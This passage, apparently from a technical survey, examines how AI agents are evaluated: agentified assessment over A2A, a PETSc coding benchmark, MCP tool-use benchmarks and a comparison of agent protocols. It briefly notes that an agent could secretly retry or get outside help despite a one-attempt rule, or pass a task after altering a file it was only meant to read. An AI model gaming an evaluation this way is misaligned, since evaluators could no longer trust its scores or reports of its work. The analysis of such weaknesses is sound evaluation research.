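A traditional benchmark is a program written around a particular way of running a model, so developers have to adapt their agent to each one. In agentified assessment, the benchmark is itself an agent, the assessor, which sends tasks to the agent under test over A2A and collects its answers. AgentBeats, a platform for such tests, promotes this approach. Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) claim in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* that it reduces the number of integrations a developer needs for *n* benchmarks from *n* to one, provided the agent supports A2A.

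This is the same calculation as for tools and connectors, and it is similarly optimistic. A2A standardises how tasks and answers are sent, but each benchmark still has its own rules for what an answer must contain. Ni and colleagues' assessor takes "True", "False" or "Uncertain", while a coding benchmark takes source files. An agent built for one would probably need new instructions for the other.

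Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, built a benchmark of the second kind. PETSc is a large library of numerical methods for scientific computing. A test runs as follows:

1. The assessor sends the coding agent a problem in ordinary language as an A2A task.
2. The coding agent returns its C source files and the settings for running them as artifacts.
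3. The assessor passes the files to an MCP server, which compiles and runs them in a sandbox.
4. If the program fails to compile, crashes, misuses memory or breaks basic PETSc rules, it scores zero.
5. Otherwise, the assessor scores it from 0 to 100 for correctness (35% of the total), use of PETSc's conventions (20%), and speed, code quality and choice of method (15% each).

Ten checks produce the scores in step 5, and six of them rely on a language model's judgement. The score for numerical accuracy is e^(−*ε*/0.001), where *ε* is the relative error, so an error of 0.1% lowers it from 1 to 0.37.

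Three models each attempted six problems three times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.9 and GPT-5.2 32.6. Of the 54 attempts, 25 scored zero and 13 scored above 80. No model solved the hardest problem, a simulation of fluid flow. Many of the programs that ran used an error-handling command that PETSc's developers had deprecated in 2022. A pass/fail test would not have detected this.

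GPT-5.2 also judged all three models, but the team found little sign of bias. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged 12 of the same programs, its scores differed from GPT-5.2's by 1.1 points on average.

This benchmark shows that the two protocols can support a demanding test from start to finish. It provides less evidence about cooperation, because the agents exchanged only one request and one answer. A2A would have let the coding agent ask a question or retry after receiving the compiler's errors, but the team chose to measure only first attempts.

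### What the assessor can't see

Under opaque execution, an assessor can judge an agent's answer and time its reply, but it can't observe how the agent produced the answer. The PETSc rule that an agent gets one attempt, without seeing compiler errors, therefore depends on trust. An outside agent could privately compile and fix its code several times, then submit only the final version. It could also search the web, pass the problem to another agent or ask a person. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents themselves, so this doesn't undermine their results, but it would matter on a public leaderboard.

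An A2A score also reflects the whole agent, which includes both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and handles its output. Ni and colleagues gave the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two different harnesses and tested both agents on 203 logic problems. One agent reasoned step by step in ordinary language and got 73.89% right. The other translated each problem into a short program, ran it with a logic solver, repaired it if it crashed, and got 86.70% right. The gap was wider on problems whose correct answer was "False", where the agents got 44% and 77% right, respectively.

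If these agents had come from two companies that kept their designs private, a reader of the leaderboard might have concluded that one company had the better model. The combined score is useful to a buyer who wants an agent that works, but a researcher who wants to know why it works, or whether the result will hold with a different model, needs the developer to disclose the harness. The assessor can still separate some causes of failure. Ni and colleagues' version records timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

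### Nobody can assemble the whole system

The toolkit tests run every program in one place, and agentified assessment covers one agent at a time. Neither tests how the buyer's, supplier's and haulier's agents would handle a real order for chairs together, each running as its owner has set it up.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why this testing is hard. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can apply controls to the whole system. Once several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, none of them can do this, and failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls apply. The open internet may not even have a common set of rules. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies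 still have to fill.

The supplier can test its agent with its own stock server and a simulated buyer. It can't install the real buyer's agent, because the buyer keeps its prompts, model and purchasing limits private. A simulated buyer tends to reflect its developers' assumptions. If the supplier's developers take "delivery date" to mean the day the lorry leaves, they will probably build the simulated buyer to use it the same way, and the test will pass even if the real buyer means the day the goods arrive.

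The companies could each provide a test copy of their agent at a separate address and agree on who runs the joint tests, who pays and who sees the results. The copies would have to match the live agents, and the results would go out of date quickly. If each of the three companies has two versions in use, they already have eight combinations to test. A2A doesn't require a company to tell the others when it changes its model.

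## How well do agents use tools through MCP?

Testing one agent with many tools is much easier than testing agents from several companies together, because researchers can run the tool servers themselves. They have built more than a dozen benchmarks this way. On MCP-Atlas, this section's main example, the best models now complete almost 90% of tasks. The best scores on some other benchmarks are 50% or lower, partly because those benchmarks define success more strictly and partly because researchers tested weaker models on them.

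The benchmarks of 2025 were small. MCPMark had 127 tasks on 5 servers, *MCP-Universe* had 231 on 11, and *MCP-Bench* had 104 on 28 (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026, *MCP-Atlas*). MCPMark and MCP-Universe check results with purpose-built programs, which take a lot of work to write. MCP-Bench relies partly on a language model's overall judgement, which can favour longer answers. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading models completed only 43.7% of the tasks in MCP-Universe.

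### A task from prompt to score

MCP-Atlas is a benchmark mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Experts wrote the benchmark's 1,000 tasks for 36 real servers with 220 tools, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each task. The prompts never name a server or a tool. In each task the agent can see between 6 and 37 tools but needs only 2 to 8 of them, and the rest are distractors. Almost every task requires tools from at least two servers.

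In one task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on online advertising. The user also wants the start date and locality of their own company's most engaging ad campaign from 2015 to 2023. The agent has 12 tools, and three are enough:

```text
1. arxiv_search_papers              find the paper and its abstract
2. notion_API-post-search           find the advertising database
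3. notion_API-post-database-query   look up the campaigns
```

The distractors include tools for reading Slack messages, looking up web domains and reading a store of saved facts. The user mentions only an "online database", so the agent has to discover that the database is in Notion, an app for notes and databases.

The experts split the correct answer into five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie for first place among campaigns, the dates those campaigns started, and their localities. A judge model compares the agent's final answer with each claim separately and scores that claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The answer's coverage is the average of the five scores.

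Scale AI reports that GLM 4.5 found the paper but gave up after looking for the campaigns in the store of saved facts, which contained only data about a construction company. GPT-5 queried Notion and reported the tie.

```text
GLM 4.5   (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4   fail
GPT-5     (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.0   pass
```

An answer passes if its coverage is at least 0.75, so an agent can miss one of five claims completely and still pass with 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers some models' pass rates more than others. Meta's Muse Spark drops from 82.2% to 71.2%, while GPT-5.5 drops from 75.3% to 56.4%.

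The judge's instructions also allow most numbers within 5% of the expected value. If an inventory server returned a count of 240 chairs and the agent reported 230, the judge could accept the answer.

Only the final answer counts towards the score. An agent can therefore solve a task in a way the experts didn't think of, but it could also pass after changing a file it should only have read.

### From 62% to 88%

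On Scale AI's early leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first with 62.3%, and half of the models scored between 8% and 44%. The most common failure was not using the tools at all, at 36% of failures on average. In another 26%, the model started correctly but stopped before answering every part of the question. Wrong or missing tool parameters caused 14%.

In April 2026 Scale AI changed the test. It switched to a newer judge model, let agents retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, so 7.5 points of the apparent progress since then come from the new rules. These are some of the leaderboard's scores from late October 2026:

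| Model | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% | ±2.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% | ±2.30 |
| GPT-5.6 | 81.8% | ±2.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | ±2.90 |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | ±3.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | ±3.00 |

The top five models share first place under Scale AI's ranking rule because their margins of error overlap. The list had no scores for GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the best current model may do better than 88.1%. Meta, which makes Muse Spark, bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025. But in May, Bandi and colleagues had judge models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score 20 models, and all three judges put the original Muse Spark first.

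The May study also used a model to label the main cause of about 6,900 failures. Problems with tool calls, such as wrong parameters or a failure to recover from an error, caused 36.7% of them. In the other 63.3%, the agent misunderstood the task, stopped too early or made a mistake with the information it had found. The weakest models still often ignored their tools, and o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failures.

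Two successive versions of Claude Opus show how failures can change while the score barely moves. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of each cause gives these approximate numbers of failed tasks out of 1,000:

| Main cause | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 84 | 8 |
| Combined results wrongly | 20 | 52 |
| Did not recover from a tool error | 8 | 25 |
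| Used no tools | 10 | 19 |
| Other | 110 | 105 |
| Total | 232 | 209 |

Claude Opus 4.7 almost never gave up early, but it failed only 23 fewer tasks than its predecessor. It probably finished many of the tasks that its predecessor had abandoned but got some of them wrong. A wrong answer can be worse for a user than an incomplete one because it is harder to notice.

### Why the same model gets different scores

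The new rules of April 2026 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score without any change to the model. Using a different test harness can also change a model's score. EvalScope's *MCP-Atlas*, for example, runs the public tasks with its own agent software instead of Scale AI's, so its scores may differ even for the same model and tasks.

Scores also depend on which tasks are counted. Scale AI published 500 of the 1,000 tasks and kept the rest private. GPT-5.5 passed 79.4% of the public tasks but 75.3% of the full set, so reporting only the public half would raise its score by about four points.

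The choice of judge model also affects scores and rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.1% and ranked second with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, but scored 74.5% and ranked fifth with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

Reasoning effort also differed between models. Bandi and colleagues ran most of the large models at high or maximum effort but left o3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 on their default settings. This may explain some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. A two-point lead therefore means little unless the tasks, judge, call limit and effort settings were the same.

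### Scoring what the agent did

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, score an agent's actions instead of the facts in its answer. They built the tasks automatically:

1. A model reads the tools on a set of live servers and invents realistic goals.
2. An explorer agent pursues each goal on those servers, and the software records the successful runs.
3. Another model turns each recording into a list of effects that a solution must produce.
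4. The agents under test attempt the task on a replay of the recording.

One task asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google, with recent earnings and a year of share prices. The explorer got the prices with a tool called `download`, but an agent that uses `get_price_history` also gets credit. For this task, the scorer looks for words such as "Apple" and "balance sheet" in the final message, although Kamiński and colleagues write that they never grade the final answer. It doesn't check whether the comparison is right, so an agent could collect all the data, draw the wrong conclusion and still pass.

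One study tested 24 models on 750 tasks across 121 servers. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Qwen3.7 Max solved the most tasks, at 51.2%, the weakest model solved 7.2%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate across models was 39% for tasks with one or two dependent tool calls and 13% for tasks with five or more. The study did not include the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so 51.2% may not be the limit of what current agents can do.

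The scorer is also too strict. Because the replay contains only what the explorer saw, an agent that takes a new route gets an error instead of a result. People who reviewed one model's results confirmed 95% of the passes but overturned half of the failures. They judged that the model had succeeded 74% of the time, compared with the scorer's 53%. The team checked only this model, so the strictness could also affect the ranking if some models take unusual routes more often than others.

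Three models appear in both this study and MCP-Atlas, and two of them rank in a different order. GPT-5.4 Mini scores 56.7% on MCP-Atlas to Claude Haiku 4.5's 40.2%, but 25.7% to 41.1% in this study. GLM-5.1 scores highest of the three on both, but its lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 35 points on MCP-Atlas to 9 in this study, even though some of this study's tasks came from GLM's own model family and seem to have favoured it. The order of two models can therefore depend on the test and its settings.

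A smaller experiment bears on MCP's advice to let agents search for tools instead of loading every definition. In the main study, each agent got a short list that included the right tools. On a subset of 150 tasks, the team also made agents find their tools in a catalogue of 1,168. MiniMax M3 had these success rates in single attempts:

| Tools shown to the model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Short list with the right tools | 44.0% |
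| 8 found by search | 24.0% |
| 32 found by search | 36.7% |
| All 1,168 | 36.0% |

A search that returned only 8 tools often missed one that the task needed. Showing all 1,168 tools worked about as well as a search that returned 32 (each score has a margin of about eight points), but made the prompts at least ten times as long. So a developer who adds tool search should probably let it return a few dozen tools rather than a handful.

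### The same functions as one tool or ten

MCP doesn't prescribe how many tools a server should have. A stock server could offer separate tools for checking, reserving and releasing chairs, or a single `manage_stock` tool with an `action` parameter. In MCP-GRANITE, Paschalides and colleagues compared such designs while keeping the underlying functions the same.

They wrote 81 scenarios in nine areas, such as farming, warehouses and smart homes, and simulated the servers so that every run started from the same data. Nine small models attempted each scenario three times with each design, for a total of 8,748 runs. The examples below are from the smart-home scenarios:

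| Number of tools | Example | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | `set_device` | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | `set_room_mode` | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | `smart_home_control` | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | `smart_home` | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. With a single tool, the model has to put the whole request into the arguments, and in more than a quarter of the runs it did not call the tool.

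The four-tool design also needed fewer calls in some scenarios. Switching on a home's night security took an agent eight calls with the small tools but only three with the four larger ones. The improvement may therefore come partly from shorter tasks, not only from an interface that models find easier to understand.

Paschalides and colleagues conclude that interface design can matter more than model size, because Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters and the best interface, outperformed GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion and a worse interface. But Llama 3.2 also won by 61% to 44% when both models had four tools. GPT-OSS often wrote tool calls that the software couldn't read. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a better interface made up for Llama 3.2's smaller size, though it does show that size is a poor guide to skill with tools.

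All nine models were small enough to run on a single modest graphics card, and most ran in heavily compressed form. Larger models may do better with ten tools or with one, so four may not be the right number for them.

### Tools tied to a person's accounts

Most benchmarks avoid personal accounts because researchers can't publish someone's email or calendar. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12 servers for personal applications, including Slack, Instagram, Notion and the workplace app Lark. The team first made valid and invalid calls to the real servers from test accounts. A language model then wrote Python programs that imitate the responses, and the team filled these programs with invented users, messages and appointments.

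The imitation matched the real Lark server in whether a call succeeded or failed for 94% of 50 recorded calls, compared with 58% for a version based only on Lark's documentation. The paper reports no such comparison for the other 11 applications.

The benchmark has 173 tasks, and a judge model scores the intermediate steps of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score in the main comparison, 38.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 37.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 0.8 on only 10.4% of the tasks. That figure is more comparable to an MCP-Atlas pass rate than the average score is, although MCP-Atlas judges the final answer and not the steps. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

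Many failures occurred because agents didn't look up details that a human assistant would. In one task, the user asked the agent to tell their supervisor, Song Ke, that they were ill and needed leave. The supervisor's identity was in Lark, but the agent sent the message to an invented recipient in a different app, WeCom. In another task, the agent had a colleague's phone number and had to make her the host of a meeting. The calendar required her Lark ID, which the agent could have looked up from the number, but weaker models entered the phone number instead or made up an ID.

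These mistakes matter more than a wrong answer to a research question, which a user can ignore, because a message about the user's health is hard to take back once it has gone to the wrong person.

### Drift, judges and leaked tasks

Live servers make a benchmark realistic, but their data changes. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 of their recorded runs and found that only 33% of the completed calls returned identical results. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned different results. Results matched 90% of the time for servers for software developers, but less than 25% of the time for some search tools for research and government data.

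A different result doesn't always change the correct answer. A search for Castleman's paper may return different papers around it and still find the right abstract. MCP-Atlas reduces the risk that the correct answer will change by fixing the version of each server and using questions whose answers should stay the same. But some of its servers pass requests to outside services, such as search engines, which the researchers don't control. Servers can also change their tools or stop working, as seen earlier with MCPEvol-Bench.

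Judge models make mistakes too. In MCP-Persona, the judge disagreed with people on 82 of 970 steps, sometimes because the agent had used a different tool that also worked. The three judges in MCP-Atlas rank models in nearly the same order, but they could be making the same errors. Fixed rules don't solve this, since those in DynamicMCPBench also marked many runs as failures when people considered them successful.

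The task descriptions can also be faulty. In DynamicMCPBench, 104 of the 750 tasks require effects that even the explorer's successful run didn't fully produce. Excluding those tasks raises every model's score by about six points.

The public tasks of MCP-Atlas may leak into training data collected from the web. Scale AI posted them on the *MCP-Atlas* dataset page, along with each task's claims and a sequence of tool calls that solves it. In the May study, 19 of the 20 models did better on the public half than on the private half. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 points for Anthropic's.

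A random split can easily produce a gap of about five points by chance, and most models would show it because they all get the same two halves. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the largest gap, 9.6 points. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a leak. The private half offers better protection, but testing a commercial model on it usually means sending the prompts to the model's developer.

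### The protocol or the model's skill?

All four benchmarks give their agents tools through MCP, so their scores can't show how much MCP itself helps or hurts. They mainly use two of its operations, listing tools and calling them. MCP-Atlas gives an agent a single prompt and no chance to ask the user a question, and DynamicMCPBench can fail an agent for asking a sensible one. A high score is therefore little evidence of how well an agent uses newer parts of the protocol, such as Multi Round-Trip Requests or the Tasks extension.

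The quality of each server's tools also affects the result. Li, an engineer who connects agents to MCP servers, wrote a program that grades how well servers describe their tools (*I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, 2026). It gave 11 of the 36 servers a D or an F, including the official ones from MongoDB and Notion. Most of the problems were parameters with no description, which the protocol allows. The program reads the descriptions without running an agent, so the grades don't show how many tasks fail because of poor descriptions. But a model that does badly on a poorly described server may do well on a better one, even though both follow the protocol.

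Paschalides and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MCPGAUGE, which found that adding MCP to a model does not always improve its results. Adding MCP also adds tools and their descriptions, so the benchmark still does not test the protocol alone.

Separating the causes would take three comparisons:

| Keep the same | Change | A difference would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, descriptions, harness, MCP | The model | The model's skill with tools |
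| Model, functions, harness, MCP | How the functions are divided and described | The design of the tools |
| Model, tools, descriptions, harness | MCP or direct calls to the same functions | The protocol |

MCP-Atlas comes close to making the first comparison, although its harness connects to each developer's models slightly differently. MCP-GRANITE makes the second, and none of these benchmarks makes the third.

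The third comparison would probably show little difference in pass rates, because the model would read the same descriptions and choose among the same tools with or without MCP. Differences are more likely in speed and in failures the model can't control, such as a lost connection or an expired token.

To detect a small effect, researchers should run every task both through direct calls and through MCP, then compare the results task by task. If 100 of 1,000 tasks had different outcomes, with 60 succeeding only through direct calls and 40 only through MCP, the difference in success rates would be two percentage points and barely distinguishable from chance. Models' results also vary from one attempt to the next, so each task would need several runs with each method.

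## Does the choice of agent protocol change the results?

One benchmark of protocols between agents tries to change only the protocol. *Which LLM Multiagent Protocol to Choose?* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran the same agents over A2A, IBM's ACP, ANP and Agora. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the work in 2026 as *ProtocolBench*. The slowest protocol took 36.5% longer than the fastest to finish the same queue of questions, but details in the appendices suggest that the protocols themselves caused little of that difference.

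### The four scenarios

Every agent in the main experiments uses the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with its randomness turned down to zero. The prompts, the computer and the workload also stay the same. An adapter for each protocol converts messages from a common format into that protocol's format and back, so in principle only the protocol changes. The benchmark has four scenarios:

- **Document questions.** A planner sets up a team of about two, four or eight agents to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research, file reading and calculation. A judge model decides whether the answer is right and scores the team's process from 1 to 5.
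- **Queue.** A coordinator hands out 1,000 short questions to four workers.
- **Failures.** Eight agents sit in a ring, each with a piece of text. An agent that can't answer a question passes it to its neighbour, for up to eight hops. Every two minutes the software kills three of the eight, which start trying to reconnect two seconds later.
- **Security.** Two "doctor" agents discuss 10 medical cases while test software tries expired certificates, replayed messages, stolen session tokens and other attacks.

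| | ACP | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: success | 5.25 | 9.29 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Document questions: quality, 1 to 5 | 2.27 | 2.51 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Queue: mean latency | 9.66 s | 9.70 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
| Queue: total time | 40.28 min | 40.45 min | 47.38 min | 54.97 min |
| Answers found before failures | 14.76% | 14.74% | 14.88% | 14.91% |
| Answers found after failures | 13.64% | 14.57% | 12.94% | 12.12% |
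| Recovery time | 8.05 s | 8.00 s | 8.00 s | 8.00 s |

Du and colleagues conclude that no protocol is best at everything. They recommend A2A for document work and for surviving failures, ACP for speed, and ANP or Agora for security.

### Where the extra seconds come from

The two queue rows give the same result in different forms. With four workers, 1,000 questions at 9.663 seconds each take 1,000 × 9.663 / 4 = 2,416 seconds, or 40.3 minutes, which is almost exactly ACP's total. Latency here is therefore the time a worker spends on one question, and most of that is probably the model writing its answer.

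The adapters account for very little of the 3.48-second gap between ACP and Agora. They add at most about 34 milliseconds per message, or about 0.07 seconds for a question and its answer, which is about one-fiftieth of the gap. In five sample document tasks, communication took between 13 and 55 milliseconds per task, whichever protocol the agents used.

The spread of the latencies also doesn't look like a slow protocol:

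| | Fastest question | Slowest question | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | 6.88 s | 14.24 s | 1.08 s |
| A2A | 6.94 s | 15.13 s | 1.13 s |
| ANP | 0.24 s | 50.10 s | 5.73 s |
| Agora | 0.52 s | 28.21 s | 5.09 s |

ANP's fastest question took 0.24 seconds and ACP's took 6.88 seconds with the same model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ANP added a fixed delay to every message. The 0.24-second reply may have been an error or a very short answer. ANP's slowest question took 50.10 seconds, longer than the benchmark's 30-second message timeout, so it may have needed a retry. Du and colleagues expected retries and timeouts to be zero or equal across protocols, but they don't report the counts. According to one appendix, a shared layer handles recovery for all four protocols, and according to another, that layer doesn't retry on its own.

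An extra model call would also take long enough to explain the gap. Agora can use a model to interpret a message before any agent acts on it, and the paper doesn't report how many model calls each question took.

The significance tests can't separate these explanations. They show no reliable difference between ACP and A2A (*p* = 0.47), and both are faster than ANP and Agora (*p* < 0.0001). A *p*-value of 0.47 is about what a single run of 1,000 questions per protocol would give. If each protocol ran only once, a busy model server during the Agora run would have the same effect on the results as a slow protocol.

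An appendix reports the same order of protocols with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But its mean latencies range from 0.1 to 4.1 milliseconds, too short for a large language model to answer a question. The figures probably measure only the time spent in the adapters, so they don't show that the gap of several seconds appears with other models.

### The cost of a connection

A later study, *The Cost of a Hop* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), measured protocol overhead more directly by comparing A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), a standard from the industry body Ecma International. In the test system, another service transcribes a spoken question, and the agents then pick suitable Reddit communities and search them. The study timed message creation, connection and sending separately.

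For a step that needs no language model, a message took this long on two Apple laptop chips:

| | M1 | M3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 7.2 ms | 7.6 ms |
| A2A, official Python toolkit | 69.1 ms | 31.5 ms |
| Same toolkit, reusing connections | 19.9 ms | 9.6 ms |
| A2A, separate Python-A2A toolkit | 30.8 ms | 35.2 ms |

Almost all of the official toolkit's extra time went into connecting, which includes fetching the Agent Card. Creating the message took a fraction of a millisecond in every case. Python-A2A took less than half as long as the official toolkit on the M1, but slightly longer on the M3 Pro. A developer who tested one toolkit on one machine could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about A2A.

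When the test included a language model, the differences nearly disappeared. The full pipeline averaged 778 milliseconds over NLIP, 781 over Python-A2A and 859 over the official A2A toolkit. In the chair example, the supplier's model might spend several seconds on a quote, so the buyer would not notice the time the protocol adds. That time could matter in a system that passes hundreds of quick messages between programs, although Sinha and colleagues measured only two hops and sent one request at a time.

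Their slowest A2A setup took 69 milliseconds per message, and the gap in ProtocolBench is 50 times that. ProtocolBench includes neither NLIP nor the Reddit pipeline, so this comparison doesn't refute its result, but it makes it less plausible that the protocols themselves explain the gap.

### How many documents, and how much noise?

Du and colleagues don't state the unit of "success" in the document questions. The figures match percentages, to within 0.01, if each protocol attempted 165 tasks three times. The paper mentions three evaluation runs, and an appendix logs 165 tasks for the router described below. On that reading, the successes out of 495 attempts were:

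```text
ACP     26
Agora   31
ANP     36
A2A     46
```

A2A's lead over ANP is 10 successes, which chance could easily produce. Its lead over ACP looks less likely to be chance, but the three attempts at each task are not independent, especially with the model's randomness turned off. If the attempts are nearly identical, the comparison is closer to 15 successes for A2A and 9 for ACP in 165 tasks, and chance could explain that difference too.

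The quality scores have the same weakness. The paper gives only averages for them. If single scores vary by about one point, the margin of error on the difference between two protocols is roughly 0.2 with 165 tasks. A2A's average is 0.18 higher than Agora's and 0.24 higher than ACP's. The judge also reads the full log of messages between the agents, so differences in how the protocols' logs look could affect the scores.

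It isn't clear how a protocol would change an answer in this set-up. The adapters pass on the content unaltered, and Du and colleagues checked that identical inputs led to identical plans and tool calls. A protocol could lose or delay a message, but the paper gives no count of lost messages in the document tasks. Web pages that changed between runs could also produce differences.

### After the failures

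Du and colleagues measure resilience by retention, the share of its earlier success rate that a system keeps once the killed agents have returned:

```text
retention = answers found after / answers found before

A2A      14.57 / 14.74 = 98.85%
ACP      13.64 / 14.76 = 92.41%
ANP      12.94 / 14.88 = 86.96%
Agora    12.12 / 14.91 = 81.29%
```

Even before any failure, the agents answered only about one question in seven. The 17.6-point difference in retention between A2A and Agora therefore amounts to about 2.5 answers per 100 questions.

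When the team tested its router on this scenario, the router chose A2A for every agent, which made the run an accidental check on how repeatable A2A's result is. The answer rate fell from 14.86% to 13.98%, a retention of 94.1%, which is closer to ACP's result than to A2A's first result.

Recovery time also changed, from 8.00 seconds in the first A2A run to 6.55 in the second. Du and colleagues attribute this 18.1% reduction to the router, but both runs used A2A, so a better choice of protocol can't explain it. In the original runs, the four protocols' recovery times differed by at most 0.05 seconds, which suggests that the shared test software, with its fixed two-second restart delay, determined the recovery time.

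### The security results

ACP, A2A, ANP and Agora all pass the tests for session hijacking, end-to-end encryption and metadata leakage. Only ANP and Agora pass the tests for transport encryption and resistance to network traffic capture.

Those failures were probably due to the test servers, not the protocols. A2A and ACP run over ordinary web connections, which can use TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. The paper recommends TLS for this case in an appendix. A supplier's A2A agent has transport encryption if it is served from an `https` address.

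The passing results are doubtful too. In the paper's instructions to its router, A2A and ACP don't provide end-to-end encryption by default and Agora has none built in, yet the results table lists all three as having it. According to another appendix, test configurations may also skip ANP's identity check, which is one of the main reasons to use that protocol.

### Letting software choose the protocol

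Since each protocol did best somewhere, Du and colleagues built ProtocolRouter, which picks one for each module (an agent or group of agents) in a system. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the description of the module and extracts requirements, such as "must support end-to-end encryption".
2. It rules out every protocol that can't meet them.
3. If several remain, it chooses by preferences such as streaming or, in a second version, by the performance that ProtocolBench measured.

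To test the protocol choices, the team wrote 60 scenarios with one to five modules each, 180 modules in total. People labelled each module with the right protocol based on its stated requirements. A plan for a scenario counts as correct only if its protocol choice matches the label for every module.

| Modules in the plan | Correct, from specifications only | Correct, with measured performance |
|---|---|---|
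| 1 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| All | 53.5% | 63.3% |

With performance data, the router got 38 of 60 plans right. The percentages for the version without performance data match 31 correct out of 58, which implies that the scorer left out two of the hardest plans. The scoring rules do exclude plans with malformed output. In most errors, the router confused A2A and ACP.

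The reason for the improvement is unclear. The team worded the scenarios so that exactly one protocol meets each module's requirements, so a router that applied the requirements correctly would not need the performance data. The data probably helped the model in some other way, perhaps because the longer prompt also describes four example systems. Nobody ran the 60 systems, so a plan counts as correct if it matches the labels, whether or not it would perform better.

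The router did run live on the document questions, where it scored 9.90 to A2A's 9.29. On the reading above, those scores mean 49 successes against 46, out of 495. The router used A2A in only about 20 of its 165 logged tasks. It mostly combined Agora for the early steps with ACP for the last one, though those two had the lowest success rates when used alone. Du and colleagues credit specialisation for the router's lead, but a difference of three successes in 495 could easily be chance.

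### Bridges between protocols

When the router gives two connected agents different protocols, a bridge translates between them. It first puts the message into a common envelope, here shortened and adapted to the chairs:

```json
{
  "src": "buyer-agent",
  "dst": "supplier-agent",
  "content": { "text": "Please quote for 200 oak chairs." },
  "context": { "trace_id": "t-81", "session_id": "s-12" }
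}
```

The bridge then copies each field to the matching field in the other protocol. For example, the destination goes in `receiver` in ACP and `target_did` in ANP. The bridge keeps no record of earlier messages and is not supposed to change the content.

Du and colleagues write that their bridges preserve security attributes as well. A bridge can copy a label or a login token, but it can't extend a protection that one side lacks. Suppose the purchasing agent uses ANP with end-to-end encryption and the supplier's agent supports only A2A:

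1. The purchasing agent encrypts its request for the other end of its ANP session, which is the bridge.
2. The bridge decrypts the request and rewrites it as an A2A message.
3. The bridge sends that message to the supplier over its own TLS connection.

Both connections are encrypted, but the bridge can read the request and could change 200 chairs to 2,000. The supplier can't detect such a change from the buyer's signature, because the signature covers the ANP message and the supplier has only the A2A one. It has to rely on the bridge to translate the order accurately. If the bridge marked the message "end-to-end encrypted", that label would be false.

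The companies could avoid this if the purchasing agent encrypted and signed the content for the supplier before sending it to the bridge. The bridge would then change only the outer wrapper. But the supplier would in effect have to support the relevant part of ANP itself, because it would need the keys and software to decrypt the content and verify its signature.

Messages can also lose information when a gateway translates them between protocols. *Agentic Communication Networks* (October 2026) proposes that the gateway should preserve the sender's authority, the task's context, the typed description of each capability and the message's urgency. The gateway in *Co-TAP* (2025) can present an A2A agent to MCP clients as a tool. If a supplier's agent presented this way needs a delivery date before it can give a quote, the gateway has to turn A2A's `INPUT_REQUIRED` state into an MCP question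 to the user. A client that can't handle such questions won't receive the quote.

Agents that share at least one protocol don't need a bridge. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a layer in ANP that lets two agents negotiate which protocol to use. This only works if both agents have already implemented the protocol they choose.

### Newer versions and related studies

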